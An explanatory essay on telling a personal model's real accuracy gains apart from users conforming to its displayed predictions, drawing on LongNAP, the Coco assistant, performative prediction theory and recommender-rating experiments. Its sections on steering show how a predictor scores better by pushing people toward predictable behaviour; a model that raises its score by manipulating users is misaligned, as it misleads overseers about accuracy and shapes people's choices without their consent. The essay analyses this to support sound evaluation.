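# Telling a personal model's accuracy gains apart from a person's conformity to its predictions

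## What an online accuracy score measures and why it can rise

A personal model is a model fitted to one person's data to predict that person's actions, words, choices or ratings. The simplest ones include a phone keyboard that suggests the next word based on its owner's usual phrasing, and a music service that estimates which songs a listener will play to the end. More recent ones use large language models to process what appears on a person's screen over days or weeks and predict what the person will do next or whether they would welcome help at that moment.

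Developers measure such a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what the person does. In passive evaluation, they score the model on behaviour recorded while the person saw none of its predictions. In online evaluation, they score it on the behaviour of people who are using it, so its predictions can affect the behaviour being scored.

A rise in an online score is therefore ambiguous. The model may have come to fit the person better, or the person may have moved toward the model's predictions because they were on the screen or because an assistant acted on them. This second change is called conformity. Detecting it directly would require knowing the person's unassisted behaviour, meaning what they would have done on that occasion with no prediction in view, and nobody can observe that once the prediction has appeared.

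### Passive evaluation: LongNAP

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues built a personal model called LongNAP and tested it passively on an existing archive of phone screenshots from 20 people. The archive covered 1,837 hours of screen time from 16 March to 12 April 2021. A vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text) turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The team trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data, validated it on the third and tested it on the fourth. Each model predicted the person's next eight actions from the previous 16.

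Requiring exact matches is impractical when a person might do thousands of different things next, so a second language model rated how similar the predicted sequence was to the recorded one, from 0 to 1. LongNAP averaged 0.38. The best baseline, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash prompted with retrieved pieces of the person's history, averaged 0.27. Shaikh and colleagues also counted a prediction as well aligned if it was rated at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main activity is right and some details or the order are wrong. LongNAP's predictions met this threshold 17.1% of the time.

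People using their phones in April 2021 could not react to a model that did not exist yet, so conformity did not contribute to the gap between 0.27 and 0.38. The result has other weaknesses. The "true" actions are machine-written captions, and the same judge supplied both the training reward and the test score. Two authors also compared outputs by hand, and LongNAP won 79% of its pairings, which is some evidence that its lead isn't an artefact of the judge.

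Gemini with no training and no personal history scored 0.40 on one participant, who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and 0.21 on another. So even a passive score depends on both the quality of the model and the regularity of the person, and it will rise if the person becomes more regular while the model stays the same.

Passive evaluation is not enough, mostly because recordings show what people did but not whether they would have liked help with it. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) looked at 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a large language-processing conference, and found that all of them evaluated offline and only two ran studies with real end users. When the same team interviewed 21 users of its own personalised research tool, it found nine kinds of error that its automated judges had missed, such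 as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. Personal models will also be put to real use eventually, whatever evaluators prefer. Shaikh and colleagues have released a version of their system that trains continuously on its user, and a demonstration assistant, SleepWalk, that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out. When an assistant like that is running, its predictions partly cause what happens next on the device.

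### Online evaluation: Coco

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a proactive desktop assistant that is a good example of the online case. A model running on the user's machine processes screenshots, keystrokes and clicks in intervals of several seconds. For each interval, it writes a short note on what the user is doing and outputs yes or no on whether to offer help. If the output is yes, a small pop-up appears with a one-line description and a button, and the full suggestion appears only if the user clicks. The user's reactions then become training examples. In the user study, the system used them to revise a list of written rules in its prompt, without changing the model's weights.

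Ten people used Coco for a week during their ordinary work. Over that week its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

F1 combines two simpler quantities. Take the number of hits $H$ (the model offers help and help is wanted), false alarms $A$ (it offers and help is not wanted) and misses $M$ (it stays silent and help is wanted). Precision is the share of offers that are hits, and recall is the share of wanted occasions on which the model made an offer:

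$$\text{precision} = \frac{H}{H+A}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{H}{H+M}$$

F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2H}{2H + A + M}$$

Correct silences appear nowhere in the formula. A model gets no credit for the hours in which it rightly left someone alone.

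In Coco's user study, the user's reactions determine whether help was "wanted". A thumbs-up on a suggestion counts as a hit. A thumbs-down counts as a false alarm, as does a pop-up that the user dismisses or lets expire. If the user asks for help unprompted while Coco is silent, that counts as a miss. Shao and colleagues call their figure an F1 proxy because the study has no separate record of whether help would have been useful at a given moment. They note in a footnote that it may undercount misses, since people can want help without asking for it. This matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because if people ask less and less as the week goes on, the undercount grows and F1 rises.

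Coco's measures follow *Proactive Agent* (Lu et al., 2024), which defines a hit as a proposed task that the user accepts. Lu and colleagues write that high accuracy demonstrates "a good understanding of user needs, as most of its predictions are accepted". That inference needs checking, because users can accept more proposals for reasons unrelated to how well the model understands their needs.

A comparison group would help to check this, but Shao and colleagues report none for the user study in the main text or appendices. All ten people used the adapting version. The researchers assigned nothing at random and did not score a frozen model (a copy that stops updating at a set date) alongside the live one. They did switch off the feature that lets users edit Coco's learned rules, so nobody could raise the score by rewriting the rules by hand.

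On the first day, six of the ten people had an F1 of zero because Coco made no suggestion that they rated helpful. If the starting value of 0.199 is the average over all ten, the other four must already have averaged about 0.50 that day (1.99 divided by 4), close to where the whole group ended up. Most of the rise therefore probably came from those six scores rising above zero, which takes only one thumbs-up. That pattern fits either a model that starts out badly calibrated and improves or people who needed a day or two to warm to the pop-ups.

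### A rising F1 from a model that never changes

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much users alone can change the score. Suppose an assistant never updates and makes the same 40 suggestions every week, at the same moments in the same routine.

| Invented week | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 10 | 30 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
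| User mostly stops asking | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| User also accepts 10 more suggestions | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

In the first week, the user accepts 10 of the 40 suggestions and asks for help unprompted 50 times, which gives an F1 of 20/100. Then the user tires of asking, or takes the questions to another chatbot, and makes only 10 unprompted requests. Recall triples and F1 rises to 20/60. Finally, the user starts to accept 10 suggestions that they used to dismiss. Each one adds a hit and removes a false alarm, so F1 rises to 40/70.

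F1 has nearly tripled without any change to the model. Coco's score rose by a factor of about 2.6. User behaviour alone can produce a rise of this size, so the size of the rise is no evidence that the model improved. This doesn't show that Coco's users behaved this way, and Coco's rules did change during the week.

### Rival explanations

Developers hope that the score rises through learning, meaning that the model gets better at fitting behaviour that has not itself changed. For example, a user dismisses two pop-ups while proofreading, the assistant updates, and it stops interrupting during proofreading, though the user behaves as before. There is decent evidence that Coco's method can do this. Shao and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark of recorded computer sessions, for which a language model playing four personas had fixed in advance when each persona would want help. With the same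 base model as in the user study, F1 on sessions later than the training sessions was 0.186 without adaptation and 0.483 with it. Because the labels were fixed, this improvement is learning. But the personas were simulated, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the rise among the ten real users also came from learning.

The Coco paper's appendix contains an example of conformity. While one participant was studying new material, Coco suggested generating quiz questions. She began doing so repeatedly, and over the following days Coco became better calibrated to her new habit. Shao and colleagues present the episode as a promising form of help, and it may well have been good for her. But the rise in her score reflects both the model's adaptation and her conformity. Coco adapted to a habit it had suggested, and her score rose partly because she now did something Coco was set up to offer.

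People's behaviour also drifts, meaning that it changes for reasons unconnected with any model. If a student finishes a chaotic exam period and settles into writing a thesis, with the same document open every morning, any reasonably good predictor will do better on her in the second month than in the first. Shaikh and colleagues describe the distribution of a person's behaviour as always shifting. Drift can also make behaviour harder to predict, so a model may be learning even while its score stays flat.

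A person can also get better at operating the tool, as someone who dictates messages learns to speak in short, clear phrases. *X2T* (2022), a study of an adaptive typing interface of the same name, used replays to separate this effect from the machine's improvement. It recorded people's inputs as they did the same task with X2T and with a default interface, then fed both sets to X2T. The interface performed worse on the inputs meant for the default, so the users had adjusted to X2T in particular. *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (Cheamanunkul and Freund, 2014) likewise found that the machine's adaptation and the writers' adaptation both significantly affected how fast people could enter text. An adjustment like this may be harmless or even welcome, but it isn't an improvement in the model of the person.

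Some users deliberately teach the model. Someone who wants more jazz from a music service may skip everything else for a week, including songs they would normally enjoy. Their behaviour becomes easy to predict, but it no longer matches what they would play if nothing were tracking them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested for such behaviour in five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Participants who believed that their answers would train an AI proposer were more likely to refuse unfair splits, even when they could not benefit from the trained AI themselves. They continued to do so when they were invited back later and told that their answers would not train an AI.

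It is less clear how deliberate this was. Kool says in Washington University in St. Louis' account of the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that the team did not ask about motives, and that the setting may just have brought out people's existing dislike of unfair offers. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the personal-model case. It describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player and were told different things about its algorithm. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a later survey, nearly half the participants described doing something similar on the platforms they use, including some who ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it.

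The remaining explanations concern which cases are scored. An assistant that makes predictions only in easy cases will look more accurate. When LongNAP's score is restricted to the tenth of cases where its repeated predictions agreed most closely, the share of well-aligned predictions rises from 17.1% to 25.9%, with the same model and the same people. It is fine for an assistant to keep quiet when unsure, but comparing this month's easy cases with last month's full set would be a mistake. Case selection may also partly explain the gains of a coding assistant described in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025). Programmers accepted 4.9% of its suggestions when they appeared at once, 15.4% after a fixed delay was added and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the programmer. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* attributes the increase to better timing, but a delay presumably also removes the suggestions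 that would have appeared while a programmer was typing without a pause, which were the most likely to fail.

An average score can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, note that repeated bad experiences with proactive assistants lead users to ignore the suggestions or disable the feature. For example, if five users score 0.1 and five score 0.5, the average is 0.30. If three of the low scorers then uninstall the assistant, the average rises to 0.39, even though nobody's experience has improved. Field studies can have this problem when they report only on people who stayed to the end. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), for instance, bases its usability ratings on the 15 developers who completed all five days. User departures seem a poor explanation for Coco's rise, because all six people who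 began at zero later received suggestions that they rated helpful.

### Why random assignment helps

A before-and-after comparison combines all of these. Between Monday and Sunday the model updated, the user got used to the pop-ups, a deadline passed and perhaps somebody quit, and the difference between the two scores reflects all of those changes. The coding assistant's three phases have the same problem, since they followed one another in time. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) makes this point about systems in which a person controls a machine through muscle signals and both adapt to each other, where records of their interaction do not in general determine how the person adapts.

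Random assignment separates one cause from the others. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person gets the adapting assistant or a frozen one, or whether a prediction appears on a given occasion. The toss is unrelated to anyone's deadlines, skill or patience, so on average the two conditions have the same drift and the same mix of easy and hard moments. Any difference between them must then come from what the coin decided or from chance. Cen and colleagues can attribute the 1.9-fold difference to what people believed about the algorithm because they varied its description at random while controlling the actual recommendations. A before-and-after study of the same music player would have mixed the effect of that belief with the effects of growing familiarity and a changing choice of songs.

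The researcher still has to choose what to randomise, because the comparison isolates only the effect of that choice. Randomly assigning people to an adapting or a frozen Coco would measure the whole effect of adaptation, including any conformity that the adapted suggestions caused. Randomly hiding single predictions would instead measure the effect of showing them. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of proactive help from a language model, compared three conditions. Each participant worked through one block in which the system adapted to their behaviour, one in which it adapted in the opposite direction and one in which it responded at random. If people merely grew more willing to accept help of any kind, acceptance should rise in all three, whereas a benefit from adaptation should appear as a difference between them. In a study as small as Coco's, with ten people,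 random assignment could easily put most of the enthusiasts in one group. And if dissatisfied users quit one version more often than the other, the two groups stop being comparable, even if they were assigned at random.

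## Splitting an accuracy gain into learning and steering

Random assignment can show how much a change of model altered a score, but a developer also needs an exact definition of learning to work out how much of that change was learning. The most useful definition comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory about predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the underlying worry in 1928. He argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it was about.

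### Predictions that come true because they are public

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave a more hopeful answer, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts that same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked whether a public prediction can still come true when people react to it.

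Let $p$ be the published prediction and $y$ the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The response function $R$ gives the outcome that each prediction leads to:

$$y = R(p)$$

A prediction comes true if $R(p) = p$. At least one such prediction exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. The difference $R(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$, because no outcome lies below 0, and it can't be positive at $p = 1$, because no outcome lies above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, and there the prediction equals the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, illustrate this by noting that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

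Here is an invented example for a personal model. On dry mornings, an app shows a runner the probability that she will go for a run that day. With no forecast in view, she runs on 70% of dry days. A forecast above 50% encourages her a little and one below 50% discourages her, so that

$$R(p) = 0.70 + 0.25\,(p - 0.50)$$

A private forecast of 70% would be exactly right. But if the app displays 70%, she runs on 75% of dry days, so the forecast is too low. The displayed forecast that comes true is 76.7%. It is correct only because the app displayed it, and it overstates how often she would run without seeing a forecast.

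In the extreme case, a person does whatever the forecast suggests, so $R(p) = p$. Every forecast then comes true, and we can't infer from its accuracy what the person would otherwise have done. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) similarly finds that a correct public prediction about a group is possible even where a correct private one is not, if everyone in the group believes the forecaster and does what they expect the others to do.

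The 1954 result has limits. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know $R$, including how far people will believe the prediction, and so may never find a prediction that comes true. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

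Continuity can also fail. Suppose a contrarian runs whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays at home otherwise, so that no single forecast comes true for him. If the app picks at random between 49% and 51% each morning, its forecasts average 50% and he runs on about half the mornings. The forecasts then pass any check too coarse to distinguish 49% from 51%. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomise can always find predictions that agree with the outcomes on a chosen set of such checks, however abruptly people respond, and usually needs little more data than if nobody responded. Agreement between published predictions and outcomes is therefore fairly easy to get, so it is weak evidence that a model has learned how anyone behaves.

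### Performative risk, stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, brought the problem into machine learning. They replaced the response function with a distribution map $D$. For each model $\theta$, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of situations and outcomes that results from putting that model to use. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one case $z$, and the model's risk on a distribution is its average loss there:

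$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Passive evaluation estimates the risk on data that the model could not have influenced. Online evaluation estimates the performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues then define two ways a model can be best. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it would itself produce. If predictions don't influence the data, the two definitions are equivalent.

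Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin, whose bias depends partly on the forecast, to show how they can differ. The running app is the same example with numbers filled in. (Wet days are the mirror image, and without a forecast the person runs on 30% of them.) The outcome is 1 if the person runs and 0 if not, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast for dry days | Dry days on which she runs | Average squared error |
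|---|---|---|
| 70%, kept private | 70% | 0.210 |
| 70%, displayed | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7%, displayed (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90%, displayed (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

The same forecast of 70% gets a better score once the app displays it, even though it is now five points too low, because someone who runs on 75% of days is easier to predict than someone who runs on 70%. A forecast of 90% scores best, even though it is ten points too high, because it pushes her further towards regular running, and the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for the exaggeration. A reader's comment under the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes the same two pressures, with a predictor gaining points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. Squared error reliably rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't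 affect the outcome.

### The identity

The model appears twice in the performative risk, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to separate two ways of scoring well. Suppose that an old model is in use and produces the data $D(\text{old})$, and that a developer replaces it with a new one. Adding and subtracting the new model's risk on the old data gives

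$$\mathrm{PR}(\text{new}) = \mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{old})) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) - \mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{old}))\big]$$

They call the mechanism behind the first term learning, because the developer can lower it by fitting existing behaviour better. They call the mechanism behind the bracket steering, because it measures how much easier or harder the new data are for the same new model. To get the change in the score, subtract the old model's performative risk, $\mathrm{Risk}(\text{old}, D(\text{old}))$, from both sides:

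$$\mathrm{PR}(\text{new}) - \mathrm{PR}(\text{old}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{old})) - \mathrm{Risk}(\text{old}, D(\text{old}))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) - \mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{old}))}_{\text{steering}}$$

Suppose the running app used to display 70% and now displays 90%, and its online error falls from 0.190 to 0.170. Under the old forecast, she ran on 75% of dry days. The new forecast's error on that behaviour would have been 0.210, so the learning term is +0.020 and the steering term is −0.040. The score improved even though the new model describes her earlier behaviour less well than the old one did.

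Steering in this sense can happen without a plan to manipulate anyone, but a firm can also do it deliberately. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that makes the popularity of videos easier to predict by rewarding creators for consistency. The paper also shows that a firm's performative power, a measure of how much it can change people's behaviour, limits how much it can gain by steering.

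The steering term can also lower a model's measured accuracy. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses systems that warn schools which students may fail to graduate. If a school helps the students it was warned about and they graduate, the warnings look like mistakes. Reactance, in which a person resists a prediction, would have the same effect on a personal model. If someone avoids a restaurant because an assistant predicted they would go there, the model's score drops, although the prediction may have been right about what they would have done without it.

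### Why exposed data cannot reveal steering

Developers usually respond to changing behaviour by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently bowl-shaped and if behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model. In the running example, the app first displays a prediction of 70% and observes runs on 75% of dry days. It then displays 75% and observes 76.25%, and after another round it observes 76.56%. Each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable prediction, 76.7%. The app can therefore approach a prediction that matches behaviour even if nobody has worked out the response function.

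Once the forecast reaches 76.7%, it matches the log exactly, because she runs on 76.7% of dry days. No other forecast would have scored better on those records, including the optimal 90%, whose error on them would be 0.197. Her unassisted rate of 70% appears nowhere in the log. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only these data might conclude that the model has no influence and is "just a great predictor".

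A model in this position may still be a poor one. If the app always displays 50% to the person who does whatever the forecast suggests, they run on half of all days. The forecast is then stable, and it is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 50% happen 50% of the time. But its squared error is 0.25, the worst that any constant forecast could get with this person, while always displaying 100% would give an error of zero. Perdomo proves a more general result, that a predictor can agree with the outcomes on every check in a very broad class and still have a performative risk at least as high as that of any rival.

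Developers usually guard against flattering scores with a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training. This catches a model that has memorised its training data. It doesn't catch steering if the people in the test set also saw the predictions, because their behaviour is then part of $D(\text{new})$ too. The test gives a very good estimate of $\mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D(\text{new}))$, but that risk reflects both learning and steering. Testing on more users who saw the predictions would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two effects.

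*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how badly data can mislead when a developer trains a model on a sample of people who react to its predictions, then applies it to a wider population that may also react. The paper proves upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions, making the model look accurate, while the population does the opposite. In one of the paper's examples, drivers testing a route planner in San Francisco might trust it and behave as predicted, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area avoid the roads it recommends. The developer would see excellent results until the wider release. An assistant's beta testers could be a sample of this kind, especially if the volunteers are unusually willing to follow suggestions.

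Rodemann and colleagues illustrated one of their limits with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. If a job centre had retrained a model on the changed records, the model's error in the unaffected population would, with 95% confidence, have exceeded its training error by at most 0.30 in logistic loss. The changed records account for 0.29 of that limit, and the limited sample size for 0.01. A margin of 0.30 is large, since always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69, but it is a worst-case limit, not an estimate of what would happen. The records contain no historical predictions, so the 3% includes changes that had nothing to do with any model.

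Their results do show why a larger sample isn't enough. As the sample grows, the limit on the model's excess error shrinks to zero only if the share of people who react does too. Rodemann and colleagues describe a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from it. The model fitted before any retraining has the tightest guarantee, which is a reason to keep a frozen copy of it, though it isn't necessarily more accurate than later models.

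### A two-by-two table

The identity is easier to use if we write out every combination of model and behaviour. Suppose an assistant predicts a person's next action, and its online accuracy rises from 40% to 65% between March and June. Both the model and her behaviour change during that time. All the figures are invented.

| | Old behaviour (March) | New behaviour (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
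| New model | 46% | 65% |

Online evaluation measures only the old model's 40% accuracy on the old behaviour and the new model's 65% on the new behaviour. The identity also applies to accuracy, where higher is better. Following Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, we change the model first. On the old behaviour, the new model raises accuracy from 40% to 46%, and this 6-point gain is learning. The change in behaviour then raises accuracy to 65%, and this 19-point gain is steering.

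But we could equally change the behaviour first. The old model's accuracy then rises from 40% to 52% on the new behaviour, and replacing the model raises it to 65%. In this order, learning accounts for 13 points and steering for 12. Both calculations are correct and add up to 25 points, but steering is about three times as large as learning in the first and slightly smaller in the second.

The disagreement comes from an interaction of 7 points:

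$$65 - 46 - 52 + 40 = 7$$

The better model adds 6 points of accuracy on the old behaviour and 13 on the new, so 7 points appear only when both the model and the behaviour have changed. The quiz habit from the Coco study in the previous section shows how this might arise. A rule that offers quizzes whenever the user studies new material would have added little accuracy before she had the habit. Once she had it, a model without the rule would have missed many of the quizzes. The extra accuracy needs both the habit and the rule, so no measurement can determine how much of it to attribute to each. The identity in its usual order assigns all 7 points to steering, and the reverse order assigns them all to learning.

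The gain is better reported as three numbers: 6 points from the model alone, 12 from the behaviour alone and 7 from the combination. A common compromise is to average the two orders, which gives 9.5 points to learning and 15.5 to steering. This treats the two causes symmetrically by splitting the interaction in half, but nothing about the person or the model makes half the right share. If someone needs a single figure for learning, the right one depends on their question. It is 6 points if they want to know how much more accurate the new model would have been in March, and 13 if they want to know how much accuracy they would lose in June by reinstalling the old model while the person's behaviour stayed the same.

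The interaction can also be negative. If someone's behaviour becomes so regular that even a crude model predicts nearly all of it, a better model can improve accuracy only slightly. The effect of order then reverses, and changing the model first makes learning look larger than changing it last.

Two of the four cells require extra work. To fill the 46% cell, a developer can run the new model on the records from March, as long as it wasn't trained on them. To fill the 52% cell, they can keep a frozen copy of the old model and have it make silent predictions in June. The X2T typing study did something similar in its replays, running one interface on two sets of recorded inputs.

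This is fairly simple for next actions, which the device records regardless of what the model predicts. It is much harder for a score like Coco's, which depends on how users react to suggestions. If the new model would have made a suggestion at a moment in March when the old one made none, nobody knows whether the user would have accepted it. Randomised designs can provide some of the missing comparisons.

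If the old assistant was already displaying predictions in March, steering may have shaped the "old behaviour" and produced some of the 40%. The table measures only the further change since then, so measuring the total effect of steering requires a baseline of unassisted behaviour.

### Drift

If the same change in the person's behaviour had come from drift rather than the assistant's influence, as with the student who moved from exams to a thesis, the table would be identical and the formula would still attribute 19 points to steering. This is because the algebra holds for any two sets of data, whatever made them differ.

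Performative prediction avoids this problem by assumption. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the deployed model determines the distribution, and they contrast this with the broader study of concept drift, where behaviour may change for any reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that data can change over time for many reasons and that the theory covers only one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, separates exogenous changes, which come from outside the model, from endogenous ones, which its use causes. For a hospital, an ageing population is an exogenous change. A change in when patients arrive is endogenous if it is caused by a system that predicts how urgent their cases are.

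To separate the two, we can give the distribution a date. Let $D_1$ describe behaviour in March and $D_2$ behaviour in June. The bracket in the identity then divides again:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D_2(\text{new})) - \mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D_2(\text{old}))}_{\text{caused by the change of model}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D_2(\text{old})) - \mathrm{Risk}(\text{new}, D_1(\text{old}))}_{\text{would have happened anyway}}$$

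The split depends on $D_2(\text{old})$, how she would have behaved in June if the old model had stayed in use. Suppose the new model would have scored 60% on that behaviour. Then drift accounts for 14 of the 19 points (from 46% to 60%) and steering proper for the other 5 (from 60% to 65%). Nobody can observe this behaviour in a person who received the new model, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group, such as similar people randomly assigned to keep the old model.

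### One person who remembers

The basic theory also describes a population without memory. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. That simplification may be tolerable for a large, changing crowd, but it is a poor fit for a personal model, which predicts the same person every day. If the running app shows encouraging forecasts for a year and then stops, the runner may keep the habit, but under the basic theory she would return at once to running on 70% of dry days.

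Memory affects the model's inputs too. Kim and Perdomo study a simpler case in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the information the prediction was based on. This fits a single morning with the running app, because a forecast can't change the weather, but not LongNAP, whose inputs are the person's own recent actions. If an assistant acted on its predictions, some of the actions it influenced would soon become inputs to later predictions.

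Researchers have extended the theory to deal with some of this. Rodemann and colleagues use a version in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model:

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1}, \theta_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distribution after round $t$, $\theta_t$ is the model in use during that round, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the rule that turns one distribution into the next. Habits can persist in this version, so the same model can have different effects in March and in June. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention another extension, in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in a model and so change how strongly they respond to later predictions.

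For a personal model, memory means that reinstalling the March model in June would not bring back the person's March behaviour. It also complicates the experiment of switching one person back and forth between two models, because the person starts each period with habits from the previous one.

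## How people respond when shown a prediction about themselves

The runner in the previous section responded to her forecasts according to an invented formula. Real responses vary much more. Experiments have found that people shown a prediction about themselves sometimes move toward it and sometimes move away from it. In one case, people changed what they did, but there was no clear change in how well the prediction fitted them.

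These experiments measure changes in what people say about an item or experience (changed reports), such as giving a film four stars instead of three, and changes in what they do (changed acts), such as writing a different word or giving away less money. Either can happen without the other. For example, a viewer may add a star because the site predicted four, but never watch a similar film again.

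A model that predicts star ratings can therefore become more accurate when only people's reports change, whereas a model that predicts next actions does so only if their actions change. Coco, the desktop assistant from the first section, had an F1 score that could rise through a change in either, because it combined reports (a thumbs-up) with actions (an unprompted request for help).

### Ratings that move toward the displayed prediction

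The earliest of these experiments studied recommender systems, which predict how much each user will like films, songs or products. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) examined how showing users a film's predicted rating as they rate it affects the rating they give. Konstan, one of the researchers, said in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that they knew of no earlier study of how recommendations affect users' opinions. Users tended to rate toward the displayed prediction, whether it was accurate or skewed. Their ratings stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed the rating scale, which suggests that the ratings weren't simply arbitrary. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions.

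The skewed predictions show most clearly that the display influenced people, but the unskewed ones matter more for evaluation. If users also move toward unskewed predictions, the system's measured error falls even though no one has manipulated what they see.

In laboratory experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang asked people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Their slides, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems*, describe the four conditions of the second study. Each participant watched a programme that they had never seen and that a real recommender system predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5. Participants saw that prediction, the prediction raised by 1.5, the prediction lowered by 1.5, or no prediction. Starting between 2.5 and 3.5 kept the altered predictions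 between 1 and 5.

Their measure is called rating drift:

$$\text{rating drift} = \text{participant's rating} - \text{system's actual prediction}$$

The actual prediction is the one the system made before the researchers altered it. If the system predicted 3, the screen displayed 4.5 and the participant gave 3.4, the drift is +0.4.

Comparing raised and lowered predictions shows whether seeing a prediction influences ratings, but not how much showing the system's unaltered predictions inflates its measured accuracy. To measure that, researchers have to compare ratings made with the unaltered predictions on display to ratings made with no display, and look at more than the average shift. Suppose a system predicts 3 for two viewers who would otherwise give 2 and 4, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the prediction when they see it. They then give 2.25 and 3.75. The average rating is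 still 3 because the two shifts cancel out, but the average distance between prediction and rating falls by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75, so the system looks more accurate.

In the first study, an artificially low prediction significantly lowered ratings compared with no prediction, but an artificially high one did not significantly raise them. When the system seemed unreliable, ratings did not differ significantly between people shown a high number and people shown a low one. The researchers conclude that people were not just echoing the last number they had seen. A third study showed each participant predictions altered by different amounts, and found that ratings shifted in proportion to the size of the alteration. This suggests that even the small errors an honest system regularly makes about individuals can influence their ratings.

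This evidence doesn't show whether the viewers' enjoyment changed or only the ratings they gave. A low forecast could make someone enjoy a programme less, or it could make them doubt their own judgement when they rate it.

The way a system displays its prediction also affects how much the prediction biases people's own ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested several formats in randomised laboratory experiments. Graphical displays reduced the bias more than numerical ones, but no format removed it. Part of the explanation is scale compatibility: people can easily carry a number over to their answer if the prediction and the rating use the same scale. Bockstedt says in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020) that the bias was particularly strong when the display focused on a specific number, such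 as a percentage or a mark out of ten.

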